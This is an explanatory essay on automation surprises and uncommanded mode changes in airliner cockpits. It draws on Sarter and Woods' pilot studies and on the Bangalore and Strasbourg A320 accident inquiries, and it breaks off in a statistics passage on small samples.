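# Automation surprises and uncommanded mode changes as hidden transfers of authority

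## Modes, supervision and responsibility in the automated cockpit

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something its supervisor expected. Much of what researchers know about these events comes from airliners, where the supervisors are the two pilots. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a report for NASA on their studies of airline pilots, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University traced most of the difficulties they saw to pilots who had lost track of the automation's mode or misunderstood how its modes work. A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system controls, by what means and within which limits. Pilots select many modes themselves, but others engage through an uncommanded mode change, meaning one that no pilot asked for. The pilot in command is legally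 responsible for the flight in both cases.

### What the computers do

Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for flight crews, describes three systems that work together. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, especially the elevators on the tail, which pitch the nose up or down. The autothrottle (autothrust, on an Airbus) sets engine power. Crews program the flight management system, a computer, with a route and an altitude profile, and it can steer the aircraft along them from takeoff to landing. Pilots use the term "glass cockpit" for a flight deck that has such a computer and screens instead of separate dials.

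Crews instruct these systems in two places. They use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a heading, speed, altitude or rate of descent for the next few minutes, and keyboard units to enter the plan for the rest of the flight. Airbus calls guidance "selected" when the aircraft follows the numbers on the panel and "managed" when it follows the stored plan. Crews can mix the two, for instance by leaving the route to the flight management system while setting the descent on the panel. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods just for changing altitude, at different levels of automation.

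Pilots who once flew by hand, or with a simple autopilot that held a heading, now spend most of the flight setting targets, choosing modes and watching. This is called supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors an automated system that does the controlling. Airbus tells its crews that supervising automation is simply "Flying with your eyes". But Earl Wiener of the University of Miami, who studied crews on the early glass cockpits, argued in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new flight decks require less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Wiener gathered the opinions of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines over three years. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided about how automation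 affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight.

The figures on safety are rough. A task force of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body, examined 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 through 1997. The foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2 — Automation* (2000) lists poor interaction between crew and automatic flight systems as a causal factor in 20 percent of them. The task force found several causal factors in each event, so this does not mean that automation alone caused a fifth of them. The figure also leaves out accidents that automation prevented.

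### Two ways to descend

Suppose an aircraft has to descend at a steady 250 knots. The automation can hold that speed with either the elevators or the engines.

In vertical speed mode, the pilot dials a rate of descent, say 1,000 feet per minute. The elevators hold that rate, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold 250 knots. In the mode that Airbus calls open descent, the engines go to idle and the elevators hold the speed, lowering the nose if the aircraft is too slow and raising it if it is too fast. Nobody has set a rate of descent, so the aircraft sinks at whatever rate idle thrust and 250 knots produce.

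A little textbook mechanics makes the difference exact. In steady flight on a shallow path, the vertical speed $v_z$ (negative in a descent) is approximately

$$v_z = V\,\frac{T - D}{W}$$

where $V$ is airspeed, $T$ thrust, $D$ drag and $W$ weight. For a given aircraft, drag follows from the airspeed and the position of the flaps and landing gear. So anyone who fixes two of the quantities $V$, $T$ and $v_z$ has fixed the remaining one. Vertical speed mode fixes $V$ and $v_z$, and thrust has to adjust. Open descent fixes $V$ and $T$, and the rate of descent comes out as it may.

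Airbus uses constant or idle thrust for takeoff, climb and descent, and has the autothrottle hold a constant speed in cruise and approach. An idle descent suits an aircraft high up with a long way to go, but it is dangerous close to the ground because jet engines need several seconds to build up power from idle. Sarter and Woods add that in open descent the automation does not follow any altitude restrictions the crew programmed earlier.

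For a while the two descents can look much the same from the pilot's seat, with the same speed and a falling altitude. Pilots can tell them apart by the flight mode annunciator, a strip of text on each pilot's primary flight display. It shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over when some condition is met. On an Airbus, the thrust field of the strip reads SPEED in a vertical speed descent and THR IDLE in an open descent. The buttons on the panel also have lamps, which a NASA diagram printed by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) separates from the green and white text on the displays. Sarter and Woods point out that a pilot also has to combine the strip with the map of the programmed route and the target values on the panel.

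### Mode error

Modes were causing trouble long before glass cockpits. Calvin University course notes use the Caps Lock key as an example, since it changes what each letter key types. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) describes a viewer who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote is still in TV mode.

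In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended. He classed mode errors among the slips that arise while a person is forming an intention. The person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in the situation they had in mind. In his example, a writer using an experimental text editor tries to insert the word "edit" while the editor is in command mode, where keystrokes count as instructions. The four letters delete the entire manuscript and then disable the command that would normally undo the deletion.

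A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. Norman later offered a sardonic recipe for such errors, which amounts to making the same thing work differently in different modes. In 1986, Lewis and Norman treated the problem as one for designers of computer interfaces to find and remove. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of a book on human error, keeps that emphasis and calls mode error a breakdown of person and machine together. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that gives the same input more than one meaning.

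This kind of error also occurs in cockpits. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft on which pilots enter both vertical speed and flight path angle in the same window, where a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as a descent of 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who enters the angle while the window is set to vertical speed therefore commands a descent about four times as steep as intended.

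### From mode error to mode awareness

Sarter and Woods thought the classic concept of mode error was too narrow for the flight deck. A word processor does nothing until someone types, so a user has to act to make an error. The user also works at their own pace and usually sees the effect of a wrong keystroke at once.

The flight management system can carry out long sequences without further input, and it can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it within safe limits. A pilot can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing (an error of omission), whereas older research had looked at errors of commission. The consequences may also take a long time to appear. Because both pilots can give instructions, one may be relying on an understanding of the system's state that the other has just made out of date.

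The psychology seems similar in both cases, since the pilot who fails to step in has misjudged the situation, just as Norman's writer did. But the practical difference is large. Someone using a text editor can avoid mode errors with the simple habit of checking the mode before typing. A pilot whose aircraft changes mode while nobody is touching the controls has no such action to prompt a check, and may have been right about the mode a minute earlier.

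Sarter and Woods shifted the emphasis from the erroneous action to the supervisor's understanding of the system. They called this mode awareness and defined it as the supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems". Anticipation matters because pilots do not watch the annunciator continuously, and on a long flight they do not need to. They need to know roughly when a change is due and check the right indication then. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), the published version of the argument, Sarter and Woods described the result as an expanded view of mode error, so it still includes the classic slip.

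The title refers to an old joke. Wiener liked to say that the three most common questions on a highly automated flight deck are what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth: how in the world did we get into that mode? FlightGlobal reports similar aircrew folklore, that "what's it doing now?" has become the most frequent remark between pilots since glass cockpits arrived, though nobody seems to have measured this. Even so, the questions are a decent informal test of mode awareness. Pilots who can say what the automation is doing and what it will do next are tracking and anticipating its behavior. Having to ask how they got into a mode means they missed the change when it happened.

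Loss of mode awareness and automation surprise are easy to confuse. Loss of mode awareness is a condition that can last for many minutes without anyone noticing, or pass without consequence if the active mode happens to do what the pilots wanted. An automation surprise is an event, often the one that makes the crew realize they had lost mode awareness.

### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide what is done, which on the flight deck means deciding what the system controls and within what limits. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome. People usually hand over both together, but someone can have one without the other. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book that Woods and Sarter wrote with Leila Johannesen and Richard Cook, uses the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the position of people who must answer for an outcome but lack the authority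 to take the actions they think necessary.

In American law, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command both "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. For airlines, section 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also makes this pilot responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and airplane, and grants full authority over the other crewmembers and their duties. Neither rule mentions automation. An autopilot is not a crewmember, and neither rule shifts any responsibility to it when it changes mode.

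Manufacturers and pilots' unions describe authority in the same terms. Airbus writes that the pilot flying always retains the authority to choose the level of automation, including disconnecting everything and flying by hand. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, asks in its position paper *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy* that pilots stay aware of automated systems, be able to override them instantly and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. Charles Billings, whose work for NASA shaped thinking about human-centred automation, wrote more cautiously that people who are to remain responsible for safe operation must retain "effective authority". A pilot who can disconnect the autopilot at any moment but does not know there is a reason to may have very little effective authority then.

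In vertical speed mode, the pilot chooses the rate of descent. If the automation switches to open descent without a command from the pilot, idle thrust and the target speed determine the rate instead. The pilot in command is still responsible for the descent. The claim to test is that such a mode change moves a decision from the pilot to the machine but leaves the responsibility with the pilot.

Calling this a transfer of authority is an interpretation. Sarter and Woods mainly write about coordination problems between pilot and automation, and about breakdowns in the system they form together. Wiener's slides list "shift of authority" among the issues of crew coordination without explaining it. *Behind Human Error* comes closest, describing a machine that "has taken over effective authority", but that machine is an expert system for diagnosing faults and is unrelated to autopilot modes. Better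 displays and training might be enough to fix a coordination problem, but if a decision has really passed from the pilot to the automation, someone also has to settle which changes the automation may make without the pilot's approval.

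## How an automated cockpit changes mode without a command

Whether a mode change has moved a decision from the pilot to the automation depends partly on what caused it. The pilot may have pressed the wrong button, for example, or pressed nothing at all. Engineers distinguish these cases with a finite state machine, which describes a device as a set of states and the rules for moving between them.

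### The next mode as a function

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, write that an input from a controller, which may be a person or a machine, triggers a mode change. Each component can be in only one mode at a time, but an airliner has several components with their own modes, so Degani and colleagues describe the system's status as a vector, a list of all the active modes. In a cockpit, the main entries are a thrust mode, a lateral mode for turning and a vertical mode for climbing and descending. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 modes in total. Split evenly among the three types, these would allow more than 500 combinations, though the system's logic rules out many of them.

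The rule for the next mode is then a function:

$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, u_t, x_t)$$

- $m_t$ is the list of modes at time $t$.
- $u_t$ is whatever the pilots do to the controls at that moment, which is usually nothing.
- $x_t$ is the state of the aircraft. It covers altitude, speed and the angle at which the wings meet the air, and also the targets the crew has already entered, such as the altitude on the panel.
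- $f$ is the mode logic that the manufacturer programmed.

In a direct command, the pilot operates the control for a mode and gets that mode. In an indirect transition, $u_t$ is an input the pilot made for another purpose, and the mode changes as a side effect. In an automatic transition, $u_t$ is empty and the mode changes because $x_t$ has changed. Indirect and automatic transitions are both uncommanded.

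The function has no term for what the pilot wanted. Turning a knob by mistake produces the same $u_t$, and so the same next mode, as turning it on purpose. This means nobody can tell from the mode logic alone whether a particular change was uncommanded. Engineers can, however, search the logic for transitions likely to surprise someone, which is the basis of formal checking.

In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) apply the method to a car. One rainy night Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, which overrode the cruise control without disengaging it, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal to coast down an exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and he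 lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

Here $u$ was nothing, $x$ was a speed falling through 40, and $m$ was "engaged but overridden". If $m$ had been "switched on but not set", the car would have gone on slowing. The controls looked the same in both modes, and this car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. Writing $g(m)$ for what the driver can see in mode $m$, the trap is a pair of modes $m$ and $m'$ for which

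$$g(m) = g(m') \quad\text{but}\quad f(m,u,x) \neq f(m',u,x)$$

Andre and Degani point out that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system could not have predicted the jolt without remembering the earlier inputs. An airliner is better in this respect because its flight mode annunciator shows the active modes, but the pilot still has to know how $f$ acts on them.

### Five routes to a new mode

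A pilot can change mode by direct command. On an A320, the pilot pulls a knob labelled for vertical speed and flight path angle. According to a manual quoted in *Report on the Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (Bhat, 1990), from the official inquiry into the 1990 crash at Bangalore, the mode engages at the aircraft's current rate of descent, the window shows that rate, and the pilot can then dial a new one. The annunciator changes to V/S for the vertical mode and SPEED for thrust.

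Even this route can produce a mode that nobody wanted. Rosenkrans reprints a report that a DC-9 captain sent to NASA's incident reporting system in 2007. The first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb while cleaning the throttles and the autopilot panel with a wet wipe. Neither pilot noticed the slow climb in light turbulence until an alert at 34,250 feet, 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

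**Indirect transition.** In 1979, an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg. The captain had selected 320 knots for the autothrottle, and American investigators thought he might also have pulled the speed knob, perhaps unintentionally. That would have switched the autothrottle from holding an engine setting to holding an airspeed. The autopilot, which had been using the elevators to hold airspeed, would then have reverted to holding a vertical speed. It kept raising the nose to maintain a rate of climb that the engines could not sustain at that altitude. If the investigators were right, the captain changed what the elevators were doing by using an engine control. An annunciator can show the resulting modes, but not which input caused the change.

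Some mode changes happen when the aircraft nears a target. The crew sets a target altitude on the panel and selects a mode for descending to it. When the aircraft gets close (within 200 feet, according to Sarter and Woods), the automation switches from the descent mode to a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. Airbus abbreviates the capture mode to ALT*, pronounced "alt star". The annunciator changes from V/S (vertical speed) to ALT* and then to ALT without anyone touching a control. This happens on practically every flight and is nearly always what the crew wants.

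An automated cockpit can change mode when a protection triggers. The A320's alpha floor function guards against flying too slowly. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air exceeds 14.5 degrees with the flaps fully extended, the autothrust commands full takeoff thrust regardless of the mode the pilots chose, and the annunciator shows A.FLOOR. Pilots may be very glad of uncommanded changes like this one. After the Bangalore crash, Airbus added another protection, which returns the autothrust to speed mode if the aircraft gets too slow on final approach.

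Some automatic mode changes follow a disturbance and have no obvious protective purpose. Rosenkrans also reprints a 2007 report from the captain of a Boeing 737, who was turning toward a heading of 325 degrees when the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake. The lateral mode changed from following the selected heading to "control wheel steering", which does not stop the turn at the selected heading. Neither pilot recognized the change, and they were about 70 degrees off course by the time a controller corrected them.

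**Input by the other pilot.** In another 2007 report, the first officer of a Boeing 757 set 6,100 feet on the panel and started down in "flight level change", a mode that works much like open descent and ignores altitude restrictions along the route. The captain had not asked for this and was busy checking the flight management system. The aircraft was supposed to stay above 10,000 feet until it had passed a certain point, but it was already at about 9,400 feet when the captain told the first officer to pull up. Sarter and Woods add that two experienced pilots may use the system differently, which makes it hard for either to keep track of the earlier inputs that determine what the next one will do.

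### Bangalore, 14 February 1990

Indian Airlines flight 605, an A320 from Bombay, crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on a clear day, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-231*, an accident summary by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the pilot in the left seat was flying the first of ten route checks needed to qualify as captain, and a check airman sat in the right seat. The pilot under check, Captain Fernandez, was flying by hand with the autopilots off but the autothrust on, while the check airman, Captain Gopujkar, operated the panel.

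Both pilots also had their flight directors on. A flight director is a set of cues on the main display that shows a pilot how to move the controls to follow the active mode. On this aircraft the flight directors affect thrust too, because the autothrust takes its mode from the vertical mode they are following.

Bhat reconstructed the last 38 seconds from the flight data and voice recorders.

| Seconds before first impact | Event |
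|---|---|
| 38 | Aircraft descending in vertical speed mode. Altitude capture begins at 3,358 feet above sea level. |
| 36 | Capture ends at 3,326 feet. At about this time Fernandez asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute. |
| 35 | Autothrust leaves speed mode. Aircraft is 512 feet above the ground. |
| 33 | Airspeed reaches the target of 132 knots and keeps falling. |
| 25 | Gopujkar remarks that they are in idle open descent. Aircraft is below 300 feet. |
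| 21 to 17 | The pilots discuss switching off the flight directors. Only one goes off. Airspeed is 119 knots by the end. |
| 10 | Last moment at which full thrust would have saved the aircraft. |
| 7 | Alpha floor triggers at 106 knots. |
| 0 | Aircraft hits a golf course about 2,300 feet short of the runway. |

Sarter and Woods list three ways to engage open descent on this aircraft. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, which is the direct command. Pulling the speed knob also engages it if the aircraft is in "expedite" mode. It also engages if a pilot merely selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is in altitude capture. They believe this last route contributed to the crash. They argue that the pilot cannot have realized the aircraft was already capturing its target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or to look for one.

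In vertical speed mode, turning the altitude knob only changes the target, but turning it down during capture engages open descent. The capture at Bangalore lasted two seconds, so the same turn would have had a different result a moment earlier. Gopujkar's display had different labels for the two modes, ALT* and V/S, so he had more to go on than Degani had in his car, but two seconds is very little time to read a label and recall its rule.

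The mode change had little immediate effect on thrust because the aircraft had been slightly fast and the autothrust already had the engines at about idle. In speed mode, the autothrust would have added power as the airspeed dropped through 132 knots, but in open descent it held idle thrust and the airspeed kept dropping. The pilots would have had to notice that the power had not increased.

The elevators could still have held the speed if Fernandez had followed his flight director, which in open descent calls for a lower nose when the aircraft is slow. He was trying to stay on the approach path and pulled the nose up, so nothing was holding the speed. Airbus had described this danger in a bulletin to pilots ten months before the crash. The equation for a steady descent becomes, once speed is allowed to vary,

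$$v_z + \frac{V}{g}\frac{dV}{dt} = V\,\frac{T-D}{W}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the engines at idle, the right-hand side is strongly negative, and the aircraft has to lose either height or speed. From 132 to 106 knots in 26 seconds is a loss of one knot per second. At the average speed over that period, the second term comes to about −630 feet per minute. Fernandez was in effect avoiding some 630 feet per minute of extra descent by using up airspeed, and he could do so only until the wings approached a stall.

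The altitude target had changed too. The earlier target was near 3,300 feet, about 400 feet above the start of the runway. Open descent could have engaged only with a target below the aircraft, and the targets that investigators proposed were all below the runway, which is at 2,872 feet. The guidance would no longer level the aircraft off before it reached the ground.

Sarter and Woods give a different account, in which the automation kept to the target speed by descending too fast and the crew discovered the problem only 10 seconds before impact. But the autopilots were off, the speed fell by 26 knots, and Gopujkar named the mode 25 seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods cite a trade magazine article from June 1990, about six months before the court of inquiry delivered its report, which may explain the difference. Their point about altitude capture does not depend on these details, but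 Bangalore is a weaker example of an unnoticed mode change than their version suggests.

The court's main criticism was that the pilots knew the mode and did not react. They spent the time looking for the reason the mode was active. With the autopilots off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrust to speed mode, and the court found that doing so between 18 and 13 seconds before impact would have prevented the crash. Fernandez switched off his flight director, but Gopujkar's stayed on, so the mode did not change. Gopujkar then wrongly told Fernandez that he was still on autopilot. The pilots seem to have misunderstood why the mode had not changed.

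### Which knob did he turn?

The recorder did not store the altitude selected on the panel, so nobody could establish what Gopujkar did. The court heard several explanations.

The inspector of accidents thought Gopujkar had meant to set a vertical speed of 700 feet per minute but turned the adjacent altitude knob instead, selecting an altitude of 700 feet. Several pilots testified that this mistake was possible. One admitted he had made it himself and had seen another pilot make it in a simulator.

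Airbus had a different theory. Gopujkar's reply to the request for 700 feet per minute began with the words "Missed approach is", so he may have been setting 6,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. During capture, turning the knob up engages a climb. Airbus suggested that he saw this and turned the knob back down too far, which engaged open descent. Its evidence was a small rise in commanded thrust at about the right time.

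Two of the court's three technical assessors, both airline pilots, rejected Airbus's theory. They examined takeoffs and test flights and found that commanded thrust jumps as soon as a climb mode engages. Commanded thrust, recorded as a pressure ratio, should therefore have risen to about 1.28 or more, but it reached only 1.02. They also doubted the wrong-knob theory and thought the remote possibility of a computer malfunction deserved investigation. The third assessor preferred Airbus's theory because the wrong knob could not account for the small rise in thrust. He dismissed a malfunction because the computers had worked normally before and after.

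Bhat concluded that identifying the cause was "not possible", but elsewhere in the report he called it a probability that Gopujkar had turned the wrong knob. He also suggested that Gopujkar may have reached for the altitude knob to set 6,000 feet, then dialed 700 because Fernandez had just said that number. He recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that turns up and down. The Indian government declared that turning the wrong knob was the most probable cause.

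That judgment seems reasonable on the testimony, though it doesn't explain the small rise in thrust. It makes little difference to how the event is classified, because unless the computers malfunctioned, Gopujkar turned the altitude knob during the capture and got a mode he had not asked for, whether or not he meant to turn that knob. If he did mistake the knob, open descent required both the slip and an indirect transition, because the same slip a few seconds earlier would have left the aircraft in vertical speed mode with an absurd target.

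### Strasbourg and the shared window

On 20 January 1992 another A320 crashed into Mont Sainte-Odile, near Strasbourg in France, after descending abnormally fast. Rosenkrans quotes a passage of the official report in which the investigators attributed the rapid descent to an unintentional command by the crew, who believed that the autopilot was in a different vertical mode from the one selected.

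A pilot can make such a mistake with the shared window that Sarter and Woods describe, where an entry meant as 2.5 degrees can command 2,500 feet per minute. The A320 has this kind of window, since the manual in the Bangalore inquiry refers to a single knob and window for vertical speed and flight path angle.

On the investigators' finding, the Strasbourg accident was a mode error in Norman's original sense, and the mode stayed the same throughout. The accident is therefore good evidence that confusion about modes can be fatal, but it provides little evidence about automation that changes what it is doing by itself.

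Degani and colleagues attribute mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves, and predicting the next transition. The crew at Strasbourg misidentified the mode. At Bangalore, Gopujkar correctly identified the mode about ten seconds after it engaged, but if he did turn the altitude knob, he had failed to predict the transition. Neither pilot then acted as though open descent meant that the engines would stay at idle while the speed fell. It remains unclear why two experienced pilots let this happen, and an Airbus test pilot told the court that probably nobody would ever know.

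### Armed modes and delayed effects

Altitude capture depends on an earlier crew input. While the aircraft descends in vertical speed mode, the altitude mode is armed, and it engages once the aircraft is close enough to the target. A generic display that NASA designed for research, which Rosenkrans reproduces, shows the active modes in green on one line and the armed modes in white on the line below. A pilot can see which mode is due next but has to work out when it will engage.

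An armed mode separates the pilot's input from its effect. The pilot acts at time $t_0$, and the mode changes at a later time $t_1$, when $x$ meets the condition. By then the pilot may be doing something else, or nothing. Whoever set the altitude at Bangalore did so earlier in the flight, and the setting took effect while the crew were finishing their preparations to land. In Degani's car the delay was ten miles, or about ten minutes at 60 miles per hour.

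People usually catch slips because they see the wrong result while they still remember the action. When the effects of an inadvertent mode selection are delayed, the pilot may not connect them with anything he did, or the pilot who sees them may not be the one who made the selection.

At $t_1$, the pilot can only notice the change and either accept it or stop it. If the earlier input was wrong and nobody stops its effect, an error of action becomes a failure to intervene, and in the record the crew appears only to have watched. Even when the earlier input was correct, as the altitude target at Bangalore seems to have been, the crew has to remember it to know what their next input will do.

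Bhat wrote that the crash resulted from what the pilots did not do in the 25 seconds after the mode changed, and pushing the thrust levers forward in that time would have saved the aircraft. But two earlier omissions also mattered. The crew had not switched off the flight directors during the landing checks, and they had not set 6,000 feet on the panel. According to the Indian government, setting that altitude would have prevented the accident, because open descent cannot engage when the selected altitude is above the aircraft. The pilots could not have seen any effect of either omission at the time.

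## What Sarter and Woods found in their studies of pilots

The Bangalore inquiry established what two pilots did on one approach, but it could not show whether other pilots would have predicted the mode change any better. Sarter and Woods studied this question with ordinary airline pilots. They collected descriptions of surprises, watched crews learning to fly a glass cockpit, and then built a simulated flight around the difficulties they had recorded. All three studies concerned the Boeing 737-300. They later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation does more by itself.

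### Surprises that pilots remembered

For the first study, published in 1992, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. About 15 percent (135) replied. On average, these pilots had flown the 737-300 for 944 hours and had more than 7,700 flying hours in total. Sixty-seven percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

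Both statements came from Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 crews. Among his pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent agreed with the statement about surprises and about 20 percent with the one about modes. Sarter and Woods say their ratings basically replicate his. That is true for surprises, but their figure for modes is more than twice his. Experience probably explains much of the gap, because 51 percent of their pilots with less than 1,200 hours agreed with the statement about modes, compared with less than a third of the rest.

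Sarter and Woods could learn little from ratings about what surprised the pilots, so they also asked each pilot to describe as many incidents as possible. They sorted about 200 reports by theme and left out anything that only one pilot had mentioned.

| What the reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | 63 |
| Entering data | 54 |
| Uncommanded mode transitions | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
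| Flight director commands | 11 |
| Which target was active | 10 |
| Choosing among several methods | 10 |
| Entries that did not carry over to related pages | 9 |
| Effects of partial failures | 3 |

In vertical navigation mode, the flight management system follows its stored altitude profile. Many pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not anticipate what it would do next. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they never entered the new cruising altitude. The aircraft then did not start descending where it should have. By the time the crew worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. The automation then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

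That incident began with the computer following a plan the crew had not updated, not with a mode changing by itself, and many of the other reports are similar. Most of the data entry problems arose because three software versions were in use at once and required different formats for the same entry. Automation surprises are therefore a much broader category than uncommanded mode changes, which account for only about one report in seven.

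The uncommanded changes that pilots reported most often involved vertical speed mode. If a pilot selects a rate of climb that the engines cannot sustain, the airspeed starts to fall. A protection then switches the aircraft to "level change", which, like open descent, gives up the selected rate to hold the speed. The rate can change sharply without any action by the crew. Such a switch might count as a transfer of authority, and it also keeps the aircraft from flying too slowly.

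### Pilots in transition training

A questionnaire only collects what pilots noticed and remembered, so Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, in 15 three-hour sessions. The crews used a simulator that did not move but had a working flight management system. Sarter sat in on the sessions, noted errors and difficulties, and listened to the crews' discussions with the instructor, who could stop the simulation to ask questions.

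Crews had almost no trouble with basics, such as typing data in the right format, after the first three of the six training sessions that Sarter and Woods observed. In the later sessions, they struggled with how the modes interact. For instance, after an automatic level-off, the pilot has to select a climb mode again before the aircraft will climb any higher. Line pilots had described similar difficulties in the questionnaire, so these problems seem to persist beyond training.

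Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who already knew glass cockpits with one who did not. Sarter and Woods thought this was bad for both. The experienced pilot had to wait while the newcomer learned the basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing things down.

They also noticed that some pilots could explain part of the automation but could not apply the explanation. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff and climb, then fail to work out what this implied for an aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, a term they cite from education research for knowledge that a person can state when asked but does not use when a situation calls for it.

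Inert knowledge makes pilots hard to assess. They would pass a written test and a check on a routine flight, because the recipes they learned in training work well in routine conditions.

### A flight built around the difficulties

In the third study, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, with an average of 1,011 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish transition training and had none. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer behind them recorded what the pilot did and said.

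Sarter and Woods wrote tasks, failures and questions into a realistic simulated flight to bring out each of the difficulties found in the first two studies. Some tested routine skills, some tested whether pilots understood how the system works, and the rest tested mode awareness. They asked the questions during quiet phases, without stopping the simulation.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. The pilots' answers about less familiar situations were much worse.

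Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. On this aircraft, the autothrottle drives the throttle levers to takeoff thrust at speeds up to 64 knots. Above that speed, it leaves them where they are, and the pilot can move them by hand. Pilots who pull the levers back at 40 knots must therefore also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the levers forward again.

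Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Thirteen of them did not understand how the autothrottle controls thrust during takeoff. The other three realized what they had missed when asked about it directly, so their knowledge had been inert. Only four pilots gave the correct procedure at once, and one of them thought it was standard but did not know the reason for it.

The pilots only described how they would carry out the abort, although a later summary by Sarter and Woods can be read as saying that they performed it and failed to disconnect the autothrottle. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case, and in a real abort a pilot might well feel the levers move and do the same. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not understand the autothrottle has no reason to expect the levers to move. The experiment measured what pilots knew and could recall,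 so it does not show how many would have stopped the aircraft.

In approach mode, the aircraft follows two radio beams to the runway. Once it has captured both, selecting another mode on the panel has no effect. To leave the mode, a pilot has to press the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a navigation radio. The pilots had to say what they would do if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic.

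Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven mentioned at least one method that works and at least one that does not, such as pressing the approach button again. In their discussion, Sarter and Woods write that 14 pilots suggested an ineffective method, but their breakdown supports only seven. The figure of 14 seems to include the seven who offered no method.

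The same problem had come up in the questionnaire. A controller had asked one crew on final approach to stop descending and turn left by 90 degrees. The crew tried two other modes, neither of which would engage, and finally switched off all the automatic flight systems. In a case like this, the pilots know what the automation is doing but cannot get it to do what they have decided on instead.

Pilots use go-around mode to abandon a landing and climb away. It becomes available below 2,000 feet if the autothrottle is armed, but only five of the twenty pilots could state this. Eight more knew that it depended on altitude but had forgotten the figure. Counting those eight as wrong would overstate the pilots' ignorance, since a pilot who expects the change at some point during the descent will probably know to look for it. Four pilots did not know when to expect it, and three thought it happened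 when the aircraft captured the vertical beam.

The vertical speed protection was the mode change that pilots had reported most often in the questionnaire. When asked what would happen if they used an excessive rate of climb in vertical speed mode, none of the six trainees and only nine of the fourteen experienced pilots knew that the aircraft would change mode.

At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the observer switched off the vertical beam. The only sign on the pilots' main display was that the beam's pointer and the flight director bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display and nobody timed them precisely. Sarter and Woods report that 54 percent could state the consequences of losing the beam. That isn't a whole number of pilots out of twenty, but it matches seven out of thirteen, so perhaps not everyone answered.

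Pilots sometimes entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would achieve it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. The pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that they treated the computer like a colleague who would understand a new altitude as a request to fly there.

### What twenty pilots can show

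A sample of twenty gives only a rough idea of how common a gap is. If 13 of 20 pilots misunderstand something, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of proportions in the wider population that would be compatible with that result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

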